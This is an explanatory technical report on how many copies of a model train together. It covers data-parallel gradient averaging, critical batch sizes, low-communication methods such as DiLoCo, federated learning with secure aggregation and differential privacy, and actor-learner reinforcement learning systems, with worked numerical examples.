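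An adapter's fixed cost can be far smaller. Fireworks AI says one of its training runs on the three tasks cost $91.79, not counting the work of designing the tasks and the programs that checked the answers. The cost of human expertise recurs, because each new surgeon has to go through the whole training again.

Running a million agents like the one in the example would cost about $15 million a day, or $5.5 billion a year.

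## Many copies training one model by averaging their updates

Engineers call the averaging of gradients that Hinton describes *data-parallel training*, and developers of large models depend on it.

### One step from start to finish

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 copies. Each copy may occupy several chips, because a large model does not fit on one. The training program gives each copy its own eight documents, and all 8,000 documents are the *batch*. Each copy computes a gradient from its eight. The chips then average the 1,000 gradients, often by passing partial sums around a ring. With this method, each copy sends about twice as much data as its gradient contains, however many copies take part. Every copy then applies the same average, so the copies stay identical.

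By the equation given earlier for averaged gradients, one learner with all 8,000 documents would have made the same change. Take a toy model that multiplies its input by a single weight w, which starts at 1. Copy A gets the input 1, for which the right answer is 3. Its squared error is (w − 3)², and the gradient is −4. Copy B gets the input 2, for which the right answer is 4. Its squared error is (2w − 4)², and the gradient is −8. The average is −6, so a step size of 0.1 raises w to 1.6 in both copies. A single learner with both examples has the error

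½[(w − 3)² + (2w − 4)²]

whose gradient at w = 1 is also −6. The copies therefore save time, but they do not save computation.

### Why averaging can teach ten thousand courses

If ten thousand copies each studied a different course, averaging their updates once would leave every copy with a diluted mixture of all the courses. The copies learn the courses well by averaging repeatedly and computing new gradients from the shared weights after each average.

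A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Course 1 requires a + b = 2, course 2 requires a − b = 2, and both weights start at 0. With squared errors and a step size of 0.25, the copy that studies course 1 would raise both weights by 1, which solves course 1. The copy that studies course 2 would raise a by 1 and lower b by 1. Averaging these changes raises a to 1 and leaves b at 0, so the model is halfway to the right answer in both courses. The changes to b cancel in the same way at every step. At the second step the copies' changes are half as large, and a rises to 1.5. After ten steps a is 1.998, and both courses are right to within 0.002.

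With ten thousand unrelated courses, averaging would dilute each course's contribution as much as it dilutes a rare fact that only one copy finds. Training would then need many more steps, and real runs take tens of thousands or more. There also has to be one set of weights that suits every course. If one course needed a = 1 and another a = 3, averaging would settle on 2 and be wrong about both. Large networks have more room to avoid such conflicts. Engineers also give every copy a random mixture of subjects instead of a single course.

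### How many copies are useful

Copies that read a random mixture are all estimating the same gradient, the one over all the data. More copies make the average more accurate, but eventually it is so accurate that further copies add almost nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, predicted where this happens from the *gradient noise scale*, which in its simplest form is

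B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the gradient over all the data, and |G|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. The gradients of single examples vary around G, and tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances over all the weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, the true gradient is 0.01, and the gradients of single examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The noise scale is 1² / 0.01² = 10,000 examples. An average over 10,000 examples has a typical error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which is as large as the gradient itself. McCandlish and colleagues' theory gives the progress from a batch of B examples, as a share of the most that one step could achieve:

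1 / (1 + B_noise / B)

If each copy handles 100 examples, this gives the following results.

| Copies | Batch | Progress per step, as a share of the maximum | Progress per example, compared with a very small batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% |

Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 multiplies the compute per step by ten but makes each step only 9 per cent more useful. At the turning point, called the *critical batch size*, a run needs twice as much data as the run that uses the least and twice as many steps as the run that takes the fewest.

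McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 images, for a network learning to reproduce pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for agents playing the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size usually grew at least tenfold during a run. This happens because a model learns common patterns first, and as its errors shrink, the gradient shrinks too while the noise remains. The theory assumes plain gradient descent and an error that curves equally in every direction, but neither assumption holds for language models in practice. The researchers claimed only that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude.

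Later measurements support the idea of a limit more strongly than the formula for it. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues took checkpoints of two language models, with one and seven billion weights, and continued training each with several batch sizes. They counted a batch size as acceptable if the error had returned to within 0.01 of the small-batch result after two billion more tokens. The largest acceptable batch was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated this limit by several orders of magnitude. When they started a new run with small batches and enlarged them as the limit rose, the smaller model needed 43 per cent fewer steps and ended with a slightly lower error.

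Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, found a smaller gap. They recorded the noise scale in 433 training runs, and for language models it reached about a million tokens. It underestimated the critical batch size for language models and overestimated it for image classifiers. Part of the disagreement with Merrill comes from how the critical batch size is defined. Aach and colleagues set the limit where a larger batch reduces efficiency by more than 20 per cent, while a test that checks only whether the error recovers will accept larger batches. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate.

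By Merrill's measure, all 10,000 of Hinton's copies could be useful in training a language model, but each would read only about 1,700 tokens per step. The critical batch size, which limits the number of useful copies, also grows more slowly than the data. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes an earlier fit, from a model with 302 million weights, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens. If the fit holds for a run of a trillion tokens, the critical batch size is about 10 million tokens. A run with a hundred times as much data could use only about nine times as many copies.

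### Averaging once in hundreds of steps

Data-parallel training needs a very fast network. The gradient of a model with 12 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 192 gigabits. A two-gigabit-per-second link would take 96 seconds to send it once, and the copies have to exchange gradients at every step. So developers put the chips in one building and join them with special cables.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a project at Google DeepMind, let each copy take H steps by itself before any exchange. The name stands for distributed low-communication training. All the copies start a round with the same weights, w_old. Copy i trains on its own data for H steps, with an ordinary optimiser, and arrives at w_i. The system averages the differences and hands the result to a second, *outer* optimiser:

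Δ = (1/N) Σ (w_old − w_i)

w_new = Outer(w_old, Δ)

Suppose a weight starts at 0.500 and three copies finish the round with 0.540, 0.510 and 0.540. The average rise is 0.030, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.530. Plain averaging gave poor results in the researchers' tests. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses *momentum*, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has risen for several rounds gets an extra push upward. All the copies start the next round from the new weight.

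This isn't guaranteed to work, because the copies' weights drift apart during a round. The researchers tested it with eight copies of a 150-million-weight language model and measured *perplexity*. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Data | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
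| Eight copies that average at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies that average every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy that takes eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo exchanged data 500 times less often than data-parallel training and still did slightly better. A single copy that learned from all the data in sequence did better still, with a perplexity 2 per cent lower (lower is better), but took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by 2.9 per cent. Extra copies soon stopped helping. When each copy was assigned different kinds of text, 16 copies reached a perplexity of 14.91, while 64 copies reached 14.96 despite using four times as much data.

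These models were tiny by current standards, at 60 to 400 million weights. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo's results change predictably as models grow, and that it can make good use of larger batches than data-parallel training can. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) points out that splitting the same batch among more copies affects the outcome in DiLoCo, although it makes no mathematical difference in data-parallel training.

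### Sending less of each update

Engineers can also shrink the updates. In *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017), Lin, Han and Mao concluded that 99.9 per cent of the gradient data that copies exchange is redundant. They cut the gradient of an image classifier from 97 megabytes to 0.35 without losing accuracy. *Learned Gradient Compression for Distributed Deep Learning* (2021) cut gradient data by 99.99 per cent on image classification by exploiting the similarity between different copies' gradients, although the total data sent during a run fell by a smaller factor, up to 794.

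Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used compression to train a language model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Each copy took 30 steps and then compared its weights with those at the start of the round. It divided the differences into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the largest 64 from each block, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position in the block. A full block at 32 bits per number takes 131,072 bits. The compressed block takes

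64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

or 146 times less. Each copy kept what it had not sent and added most of it to its next update, so a small change that recurred round after round would eventually be large enough to send. "Redundant" therefore means that a number can wait or tolerate rounding. It does not mean that the change never matters.

### Training across distant sites

Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but their number and distance apart are unclear. DiLoCo's successors make training over long distances easier. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into pieces and sends them at different steps, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round. The copies still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken chip can delay all of them.

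In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the need for groups of chips, called *learners*, to wait for one another. Each learner trains its own copy of the model without stopping. A central program holds the shared weights in 24 pieces. At every step it updates one piece by merging the versions from whichever learners have sent theirs in, then sends the new piece back to them. Learners that have processed more tokens since the last merge count for more. A learner that has been offline gets up-to-date weights from another learner and resumes training.

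The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. Eight learners did useful work for 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for data-parallel training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure and 27 per cent for data-parallel training that could not. The final models, with up to nine billion weights, did about equally well on tests. The researchers trained real models with the same pattern of simulated interruptions.

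Another of their experiments shows that merging too few copies at a time can make the model worse. They mixed two generations of chips that ran at different speeds and let the central program merge as soon as one copy sent its update. Most merges then included only one copy, and the average score on image tests fell to 25.7, compared with 37.6 when every merge waited for all eight. When the program waited briefly for other copies to join, the score rose to 37.0 and no chips sat idle.

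*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits a second. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for data-parallel training.

The Covenant run used participants' own computers. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. Because strangers might send useless or harmful updates, a program tested whether a sample of the updates reduced the model's error on test text, and the results helped decide which ones to include. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips were busy for 94.5 per cent of the time. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion weights. Each exchange took 8.3 minutes,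 although it exchanged updates only every 100 steps. Lidin and colleagues say that Covenant participants needed no more than 110 megabits a second to upload. At that speed, the compressed update of about 15.8 gigabits would take 143 seconds, longer than the whole exchange, so they probably meant megabytes.

The finished Covenant model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres and released in 2023, scored 65.6. Covenant did worse than Llama on five of the seven tests, including one that asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, where it scored 80.6 to Llama's 84.3. The two models learned from different data, and Llama had nearly twice as much, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

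*Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, reports a run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. Each machine held only one stage of the network, so no participant ever had a whole copy.

All these models are far smaller than the largest ones that companies train in data centres. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, which does not include the Covenant run, estimates the gap in computation at about a thousandfold. Large sites may also remain more economical for some time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how developers could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but Epoch AI expects them to build sites of several gigawatts first.

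### What the exchanged bits contain

A trillion weights at 16 bits each are 16 trillion bits, so Hinton is right that copies can send "trillions of bits". Covenant's compression would reduce this to about 220 billion bits, which is still billions of times more than the 100 bits he allows for a sentence, though much of the compressed data is not knowledge.

In the example with a noise scale of 10,000, a copy that has read 100 examples sends a gradient whose noise is, on average, 100 times as large as its signal in squared magnitude. By that measure, only about 1 per cent of the gradient describes the direction the model should move in. The rest is noise, which averaging the copies' gradients can cancel.

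The text that the copies read also limits how much they can learn from it. In each Covenant round, one copy read

30 steps × 192 sequences × 2,048 tokens = 11.8 million tokens

That text contained about 11.8 million bits of new information, by the rough rule of one bit per token that Thinking Machines used to estimate the capacity of adapters. The compressed update was more than 1,300 times larger, and it would be more than 250 times larger even if the text held five bits per token. The participants could have sent one another the text itself in about 212 million bits, at 18 bits per token.

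The copies sent updates because an update contains the results of computation. On average, about 17 copies contributed to a round, so each copy received the results of about 16 others. A copy that received only the others' text would have needed more than five hours to process what they had processed in 20 minutes.

At one bit per token, the other 16 copies' text contained about 189 million bits per round, or 150,000 bits a second. That is nearly 4,000 times the 39 bits a second that Coupé and colleagues measured for speech. The ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the model will have retained less than the text contained and the two estimates define information differently. The advantage is very large, but far smaller than the billions that come from counting the bits in an update. A faster connection would hardly have increased it, because the copies already spent 94.5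 per cent of their time computing.

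## Federated learning across many separately held datasets

The participants in the Covenant run could have shared their training text, but hospitals, banks and phone users often can't share theirs because it contains private information. *Federated learning* lets them train one model together without sharing their data. Each participant, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. Google has trained models for its phone keyboard this way for years, so there is evidence from everyday use as well as from experiments.

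### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, *federated averaging* (FedAvg). Each round has five steps:

1. A central server picks a random sample of clients.
2. The server sends them the current weights.
3. Each client trains on its own data, usually for one or more full passes.
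4. Each client sends its new weights back.
5. The server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples.

If client k has n_k examples and the sampled clients have n between them, the new weights are

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

For example, three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples might return 0.52, 0.50 and 0.56 for the same weight. The weighted average is 0.538, above the plain average of 0.527, because the client with the most data returned the highest value.

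Like DiLoCo, FedAvg has copies train for many steps between exchanges, but a developer using DiLoCo can shuffle the data among the copies first. A phone holds only what its owner typed, and some people type far more than others. Phones also have slow connections and usually train only while charging on wi-fi, so McMahan and colleagues wanted as much local training as possible between exchanges.

Federated averaging (FedAvg) saved the most communication when every client had a random mixture of the data. With it, an image classifier reached 85 per cent accuracy in 2,000 rounds, while ordinary training needed 99,000 steps, each of which would have required an exchange. In a test with handwritten digits, FedAvg needed as few as 18 rounds, compared with 626 for averaging a single gradient from each client per round. When most clients had examples of only two digits, FedAvg needed 173 rounds and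 gradient averaging needed 483, though some settings of FedAvg were slower than that.

Natural differences between clients did less harm. When the researchers treated each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a client, FedAvg saved more communication than it did with shuffled text. They suspect this was because some roles have many lines, which makes local training more useful.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit classifiers gave a poor model when they had started from different random weights, but a model better than either when they had started from the same weights. FedAvg therefore sends every client the same weights at the start of each round. Even so, very long local training made a language model stop improving or get worse.

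### Why clients drift apart

Long local training can fail because each client moves towards the weights that suit its own data. Researchers call this *client drift*. Take a model with a single weight w and two clients with equal amounts of data, whose errors are

Client 1: 0.5 · w²

Client 2: 0.5 · 9 · (w − 10)²

Client 1 does best at w = 0 and client 2 at w = 10, but moving away from the best value costs client 2 nine times as much. The gradients are w and 9(w − 10). The best shared value is where they cancel:

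w + 9(w − 10) = 0, so w = 9

If both clients train until they reach their own best values, the server receives 0 and 10 and averages them to 5. The clients' total error is 125 at w = 5, compared with 45 at w = 9. Another round does not help, because the clients start from 5 and end at 0 and 10 again. The server averages only the clients' final weights, which do not show how much each client's error increases as w moves away from its best value.

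Stopping earlier reduces the problem. With a step size of 0.1, the rounds settle at the following values.

| Local steps per round | Final shared weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 8.39 |
| 5 | 7.09 |
| 10 | 6.06 |
| 50 | 5.01 |

Taking one step per round gives the right answer because the clients average gradients computed at the same weight, but it needs the most exchanges. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that drift can slow FedAvg even when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients without noise.

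### Two corrections and what they cost

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, which penalises a client for moving far from the shared weights. In round t, each client minimises its own error plus

(μ/2) · |w − w_t|²

where w_t is the shared starting point and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, if both clients train fully on this new objective, the shared weight settles at 6.43 when μ is 1, at 8.33 when μ is 9, and at 8.93 when μ is 100. A stronger penalty also slows training. The remaining distance shrinks by 30 per cent per round when μ is 9, but by less than 5 per cent when μ is 100.

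FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg systems commonly discard. Li and colleagues report that FedProx raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average when clients were very different. That gain reflects both changes, and accepting unfinished work may matter a great deal if many phones are slow. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) concludes from a mathematical analysis that FedProx converges at the same rate as FedAvg and cannot reduce communication any further.

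SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each local step. Each client keeps an estimate c_i of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, c. If g_i is the client's current gradient, a local step is

w ← w − η(g_i − c_i + c)

At w = 9 in the example, the gradients are 9 and −9, and their average is 0. Client 1's corrected gradient is 9 − 9 + 0 = 0, and client 2's is also 0, so both stay at the best shared value no matter how many steps they take. But the server and clients have to exchange c and c_i as well as the weights, which doubles the data sent per round, and every client has to store its estimate between rounds.

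Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten characters, using a simple classifier and 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. The table gives the number of rounds each method needed to reach 50 per cent accuracy when clients made five passes through their data per round.

| Method | Data sorted by character | 10% of data shuffled | All data shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
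| One averaged gradient per round | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedProx | over 1,000 | 794 | 351 |
| SCAFFOLD | 152 | 20 | 10 |

SCAFFOLD needed the fewest rounds or tied for the fewest, but each of its rounds sends twice as much data as a FedAvg round. With sorted data, its 152 rounds sent as much as 304 FedAvg rounds, which is still less than FedAvg needed. With 10 per cent of the data shuffled, its 20 rounds sent as much as 40 FedAvg rounds, more than the 34 that FedAvg needed. A little overlap between clients therefore removed most of the reason to correct for drift. FedProx did badly, though the researchers used one fixed penalty and acknowledge that tuning it could help.

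### Predicting the next word on a phone

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, suggests the next word as people type. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes how Google trained a small neural network to do this with FedAvg, using phones in North America that were idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. The network had 1.4 million weights. Each round needed updates from 100 to 500 phones, and training took 3,000 rounds over four to five days. About 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences, an average of 400 each, which suggests that a typical phone took part only once. SCAFFOLD would be a poor fit here, since a phone that trains once never uses the estimate it stores.

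Google compared the result with its older model, which counted short word sequences, and with the same network trained on a server.

| Measure | Older model | Network trained on a server | Network trained on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct, on text stored on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| One of three suggestions correct, in live use | 11.05% | 13.63% | 13.75% |
| Suggestions that users clicked, in live use | 2.13% | 2.36% | 2.35% |

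Both networks got about 10 per cent more clicks than the older model. The network trained on the server learned from 7.5 billion sentences, more than twelve times as many as the phones processed, yet it did no better than the one trained on phones. Its sentences were short snippets that some users had agreed to share from Google's own apps, while the phones held a more typical sample of what people type. The two runs also used different training settings, so the data may not explain the whole result.

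### Hiding each person's contribution

Keeping text on the phone does not guarantee that it stays private. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the Gboard next-word model and recovered, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed, often in the right order. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent this. Engineers therefore use two further protections.

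*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones. Every pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say phones A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and −2. A and B share the number 13, A and C share 5, and B and C share −8. The phones send

A: 4 + 13 + 5 = 22

B: 7 − 13 − 8 = −14

C: −2 − 5 + 8 = 1

The three messages add up to 9, the same total as the original updates. Real systems use very large random numbers, so a single message looks like noise. If a phone loses its connection, its random numbers no longer cancel, so the remaining phones help the server reconstruct them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) adds a second mask to each update, so a dishonest server can't read a phone's message by pretending that the phone has dropped out.

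The masks cancel exactly, so the only loss of accuracy comes from rounding the updates to whole numbers. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol less than doubles the data that phones send and works even if a third of them drop out. The server's computing time is a larger burden. *LightSecAgg* (2021) notes that the work of reconstructing masks grows with the square of the number of users, so going from 500 phones to 6,500 would multiply it by 169.

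A sum can still reveal something about one person, for example if only one user types a particular name. *Differential privacy* limits this by making the trained model nearly as likely to come out the same way whether or not any given phone took part. Formally, if D and D′ are sets of phones that differ by one phone, a training method M has to satisfy

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

for every set S of possible outcomes. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The system achieves this by shrinking any update that exceeds a fixed size and then adding random noise to the total.

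Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, trained more than twenty keyboard models this way. They needed at least 6,500 phones per round, because noise affects the average less when more phones contribute. In one comparison they used 500 phones with a noise level of 0.54, and then 6,500 phones with a noise level of 7. The noise in the average was the same in both cases. With 6,500 phones, accuracy was the same or slightly better, while 13 times as much noise hid each person's contribution.

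Private training had little effect on accuracy. Where a private model replaced a non-private network, people chose its suggestions between 0.39 per cent less often and 0.19 per cent more often. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. The formal guarantees are looser than they may sound. For the models that re-rank suggestions, ε ranged from about 5 to 9.6, so at the upper end the presence of one phone could in theory make an outcome thousands of times more likely. This is a limit on the worst case, not an estimate of what an attacker could learn. Xu and colleagues point out that their guarantees are stricter than the US Census Bureau's.

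A small group of companies could not hide its members in the same way, because the same noise would be 1,300 times larger in an average over five participants than in one over 6,500. The companies could instead hide individual customers or patients, but other members of the group might then learn something about each company as a whole.

### Fine-tuning language models without pooling the data

The keyboard networks are tiny compared with today's chatbots. For large models, researchers usually have clients train only an adapter, which reduces how much each client has to compute and send.

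Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated learning platform, tested this in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026). It split each of four medical and financial datasets among five simulated institutions and fine-tuned nine language models of up to nine billion weights. The federated runs had four rounds, each with one pass through the local data. For comparison, the company also trained a separate model on each institution's data and one model on all the data, with four passes in both cases. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest medical model and of Qwen3-8B, a general model that did well on the financial tests.

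| Test | Model | One institution alone | Federated | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | II-Medical-8B | 65.9% | 71.4% | 74.0% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | II-Medical-8B | 59.3% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| FPB (tone of financial news) | Qwen3-8B | 69.1% | 86.3% | 87.2% |
| FiQA-SA (tone of financial posts) | Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

Federated training achieved between 68 and 95 per cent of the gain from pooling, but FineMedLM-o1, another medical model, got only a third of it on MedMCQA. It scored 46.7 per cent alone, 52.7 per cent with federated training and 64.6 per cent with pooled data.

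Sherpa.ai created artificial differences between these institutions by varying how often the correct answer was A, B, C or D, not the kinds of patients or illnesses. A model trained where C is often correct may learn to choose C too often, which would make training without the other institutions look worse than it would be for a real hospital. The differences between real hospitals may also be harder to average over. The company used a single random seed and was testing its own product.

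Averaging may harm larger models less. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026), a model with 1.1 billion weights scored slightly worse on general tests after federated fine-tuning. A model with three billion weights matched or improved on its original scores on three of four tests and lost at most half a point on the fourth. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in robot-control models trained across eight clients. Two models with three billion weights scored 97.5 and 91 per cent, compared with 97 and 96.75 when trained on pooled data. A third model, SmolVLA, scored 75.25, compared with 90. These few models also differ in design, so the pattern could have other causes.

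Similar scores after fine-tuning can hide a large gap between a federated language model and a centrally trained one. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compared the two kinds of model, both trained from scratch. The federated model had a perplexity of 238 on test text and the centrally trained one had 89, so the federated model was far more uncertain about the next word. After fine-tuning on a set of language tests, the federated model scored 53.1 and the centrally trained one scored 51.9.

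### Unequal and unreliable participants

Averaging adapters can fail in a way that averaging whole models does not. An adapter changes the model by the product of two matrices, B and A. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. Suppose one client learns B = 1 and A = 2, and another learns B = −1 and A = −2. Both products are 2, so the clients have learned the same change. If the server averages the Bs and the As separately, it gets 0 for both, and the change disappears. This can happen when clients start from different random numbers. *ILoRA* (2025) gives the clients matching starting points and combines their full changes instead of averaging the matrices separately.

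Clients may also have different computers. If a large company trains a rank-64 adapter and a small one can train only a rank-8 adapter, their matrices have different shapes, and the server cannot average them directly. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Hu and Xu, 2026) divides a large adapter into many rank-1 adapters. A client with a weak computer trains only some of these and adds the others to its frozen weights, so it still benefits from other clients' training. The paper reports better accuracy than with earlier methods.

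Faulty or dishonest clients are harder to deal with. If nine clients propose a change of +1 to a weight and a tenth sends −100, the average is −9.1, and all ten get a worse model. A server can reduce the damage by using the median, which is 1 here, or by testing each update before accepting it, as Covenant did with a sample. But secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which makes faults harder to find. *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) describes early work on protocols that try to protect privacy and still catch faults. The limit on update size used for differential privacy also helps, since it stops any one client from moving the average very far in one round. A group of dishonest clients, or a single client that takes part in many rounds, could still do harm.

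### When one shared model is the wrong goal

Even a perfect method for correcting drift gives some clients a model that suits them badly. In the earlier example, the best shared weight is 9. Client 1's error is 40.5 at that weight, but would be 0 if client 1 had trained alone. A company with unusual work would have the same problem, because averaging favors the needs of most participants, or of those with the most data.

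Google avoids much of this by training separate keyboard models for each combination of language and region. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained different Spanish models for Spain, Mexico and Argentina. Personalised federated learning does this more flexibly. *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a system in which each language family has its own adapter and the server averages an adapter only among clients that use it. *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, 2025) describes a method that groups clients automatically by how similarly the model responds to their data, trains one adapter per group, and lets each client choose which adapters to use. This did better than a single shared adapter when clients worked in very different fields.

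AI agents working for different companies could pool what they learn in the same way. The results suggest that one shared adapter would help a hundred accounting firms with similar clients and software more than a hundred companies in unrelated industries, which would do better sharing in smaller groups. There is little direct evidence about companies, though. The keyboard is one company's product running on many phones, and Sherpa.ai's institutions were simulated.

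The keyboard also gets correct answers from users without extra effort on their part, because they type the next word anyway. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, says the system's uses mostly rely on answers of this kind. Many agents would lack them. An agent that drafts contracts, for example, may not find out for months whether a clause was a mistake, so its copies would have much less to learn from between rounds.

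## Robots and simulated agents that pool their experience

Unlike most agents that draft contracts, game-playing programs and robots often have a record of whether each attempt worked. A video game gives a score after every match, for example, and a robot arm can measure whether its gripper is holding anything. Researchers use such records to train one policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, on the experience of many agents at once. When the agents are robots or vehicles, engineers call this *fleet learning*.

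### Actors and learners

Most of these systems run in a loop. Many *actors*, each running a copy of the policy, play the game or do the task, and each records a *trajectory* of its observations, actions and rewards. The actors send their trajectories to a *learner*, a program that computes gradients from them and updates the weights. The actors then fetch the new weights and continue. Only the learner needs powerful training hardware, so the actors can run on ordinary processors.

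*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced A3C, an early method closer to averaging gradients than to pooling experience. Each copy played its own game, computed its own gradients and applied them to shared weights without waiting for the others. More copies made training faster on all five Atari games in the comparison. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) introduced Ape-X, in which the copies put their experience into a shared memory instead. A single learner trained on that experience, favouring the steps with the highest priority scores.

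In *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), the actors sent whole trajectories to the learner, which processed them in large batches. IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach a score that A3C approached after seven and a half days. The largest of these systems, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months by playing against itself and beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between teams of five (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

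| System | Actors | What they send |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 16 on one computer in the original version, 210 in a later one | Gradients |
| Ape-X | 360 | Single steps of play, with a priority for each |
| IMPALA | 150 to 210 when learning 30 tasks | Trajectories |
| OpenAI Five | About 128,000 processor cores in 2018 | Stretches of play |

### Learning from an older policy's experience

An IMPALA actor fetches the latest weights at the start of each trajectory. The learner may update the weights several times before it uses that trajectory, so the trajectory shows how well an older policy did.

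Suppose an agent can go left, for a reward of 0, or right, for a reward of 1. The old policy went right 20 per cent of the time, and the current one goes right 60 per cent of the time. The average reward in the old data is 0.2, but the current policy would earn 0.6. The learner can correct for this with *importance weighting*, which multiplies each result by the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for going right and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for going left. The weighted average is then

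0.2 × 3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0 = 0.6

which is correct. Over many steps, however, the weights multiply. Ten steps with a weight of 3 give a combined weight of 59,049, so a single lucky trajectory could swamp all the others.

Espeholt and colleagues' method, V-trace, caps the weights. Let x_t be the situation at step t, a_t the action and r_t the reward. V(x) is the learner's current estimate of the future reward from situation x, and γ is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The old policy is μ and the current one is π. The learner trains V(x_s) towards the target

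v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) · (c_s · … · c_(t−1)) · δ_t

where the sum runs over the n steps from t = s and

δ_t = ρ_t · (r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t))

ρ_t = min(ρ̄, π(a_t|x_t) / μ(a_t|x_t))

c_t = min(c̄, π(a_t|x_t) / μ(a_t|x_t))

The bracketed part of δ_t measures how much better a step turned out than the learner expected. Espeholt and colleagues set both caps, ρ̄ and c̄, to 1.

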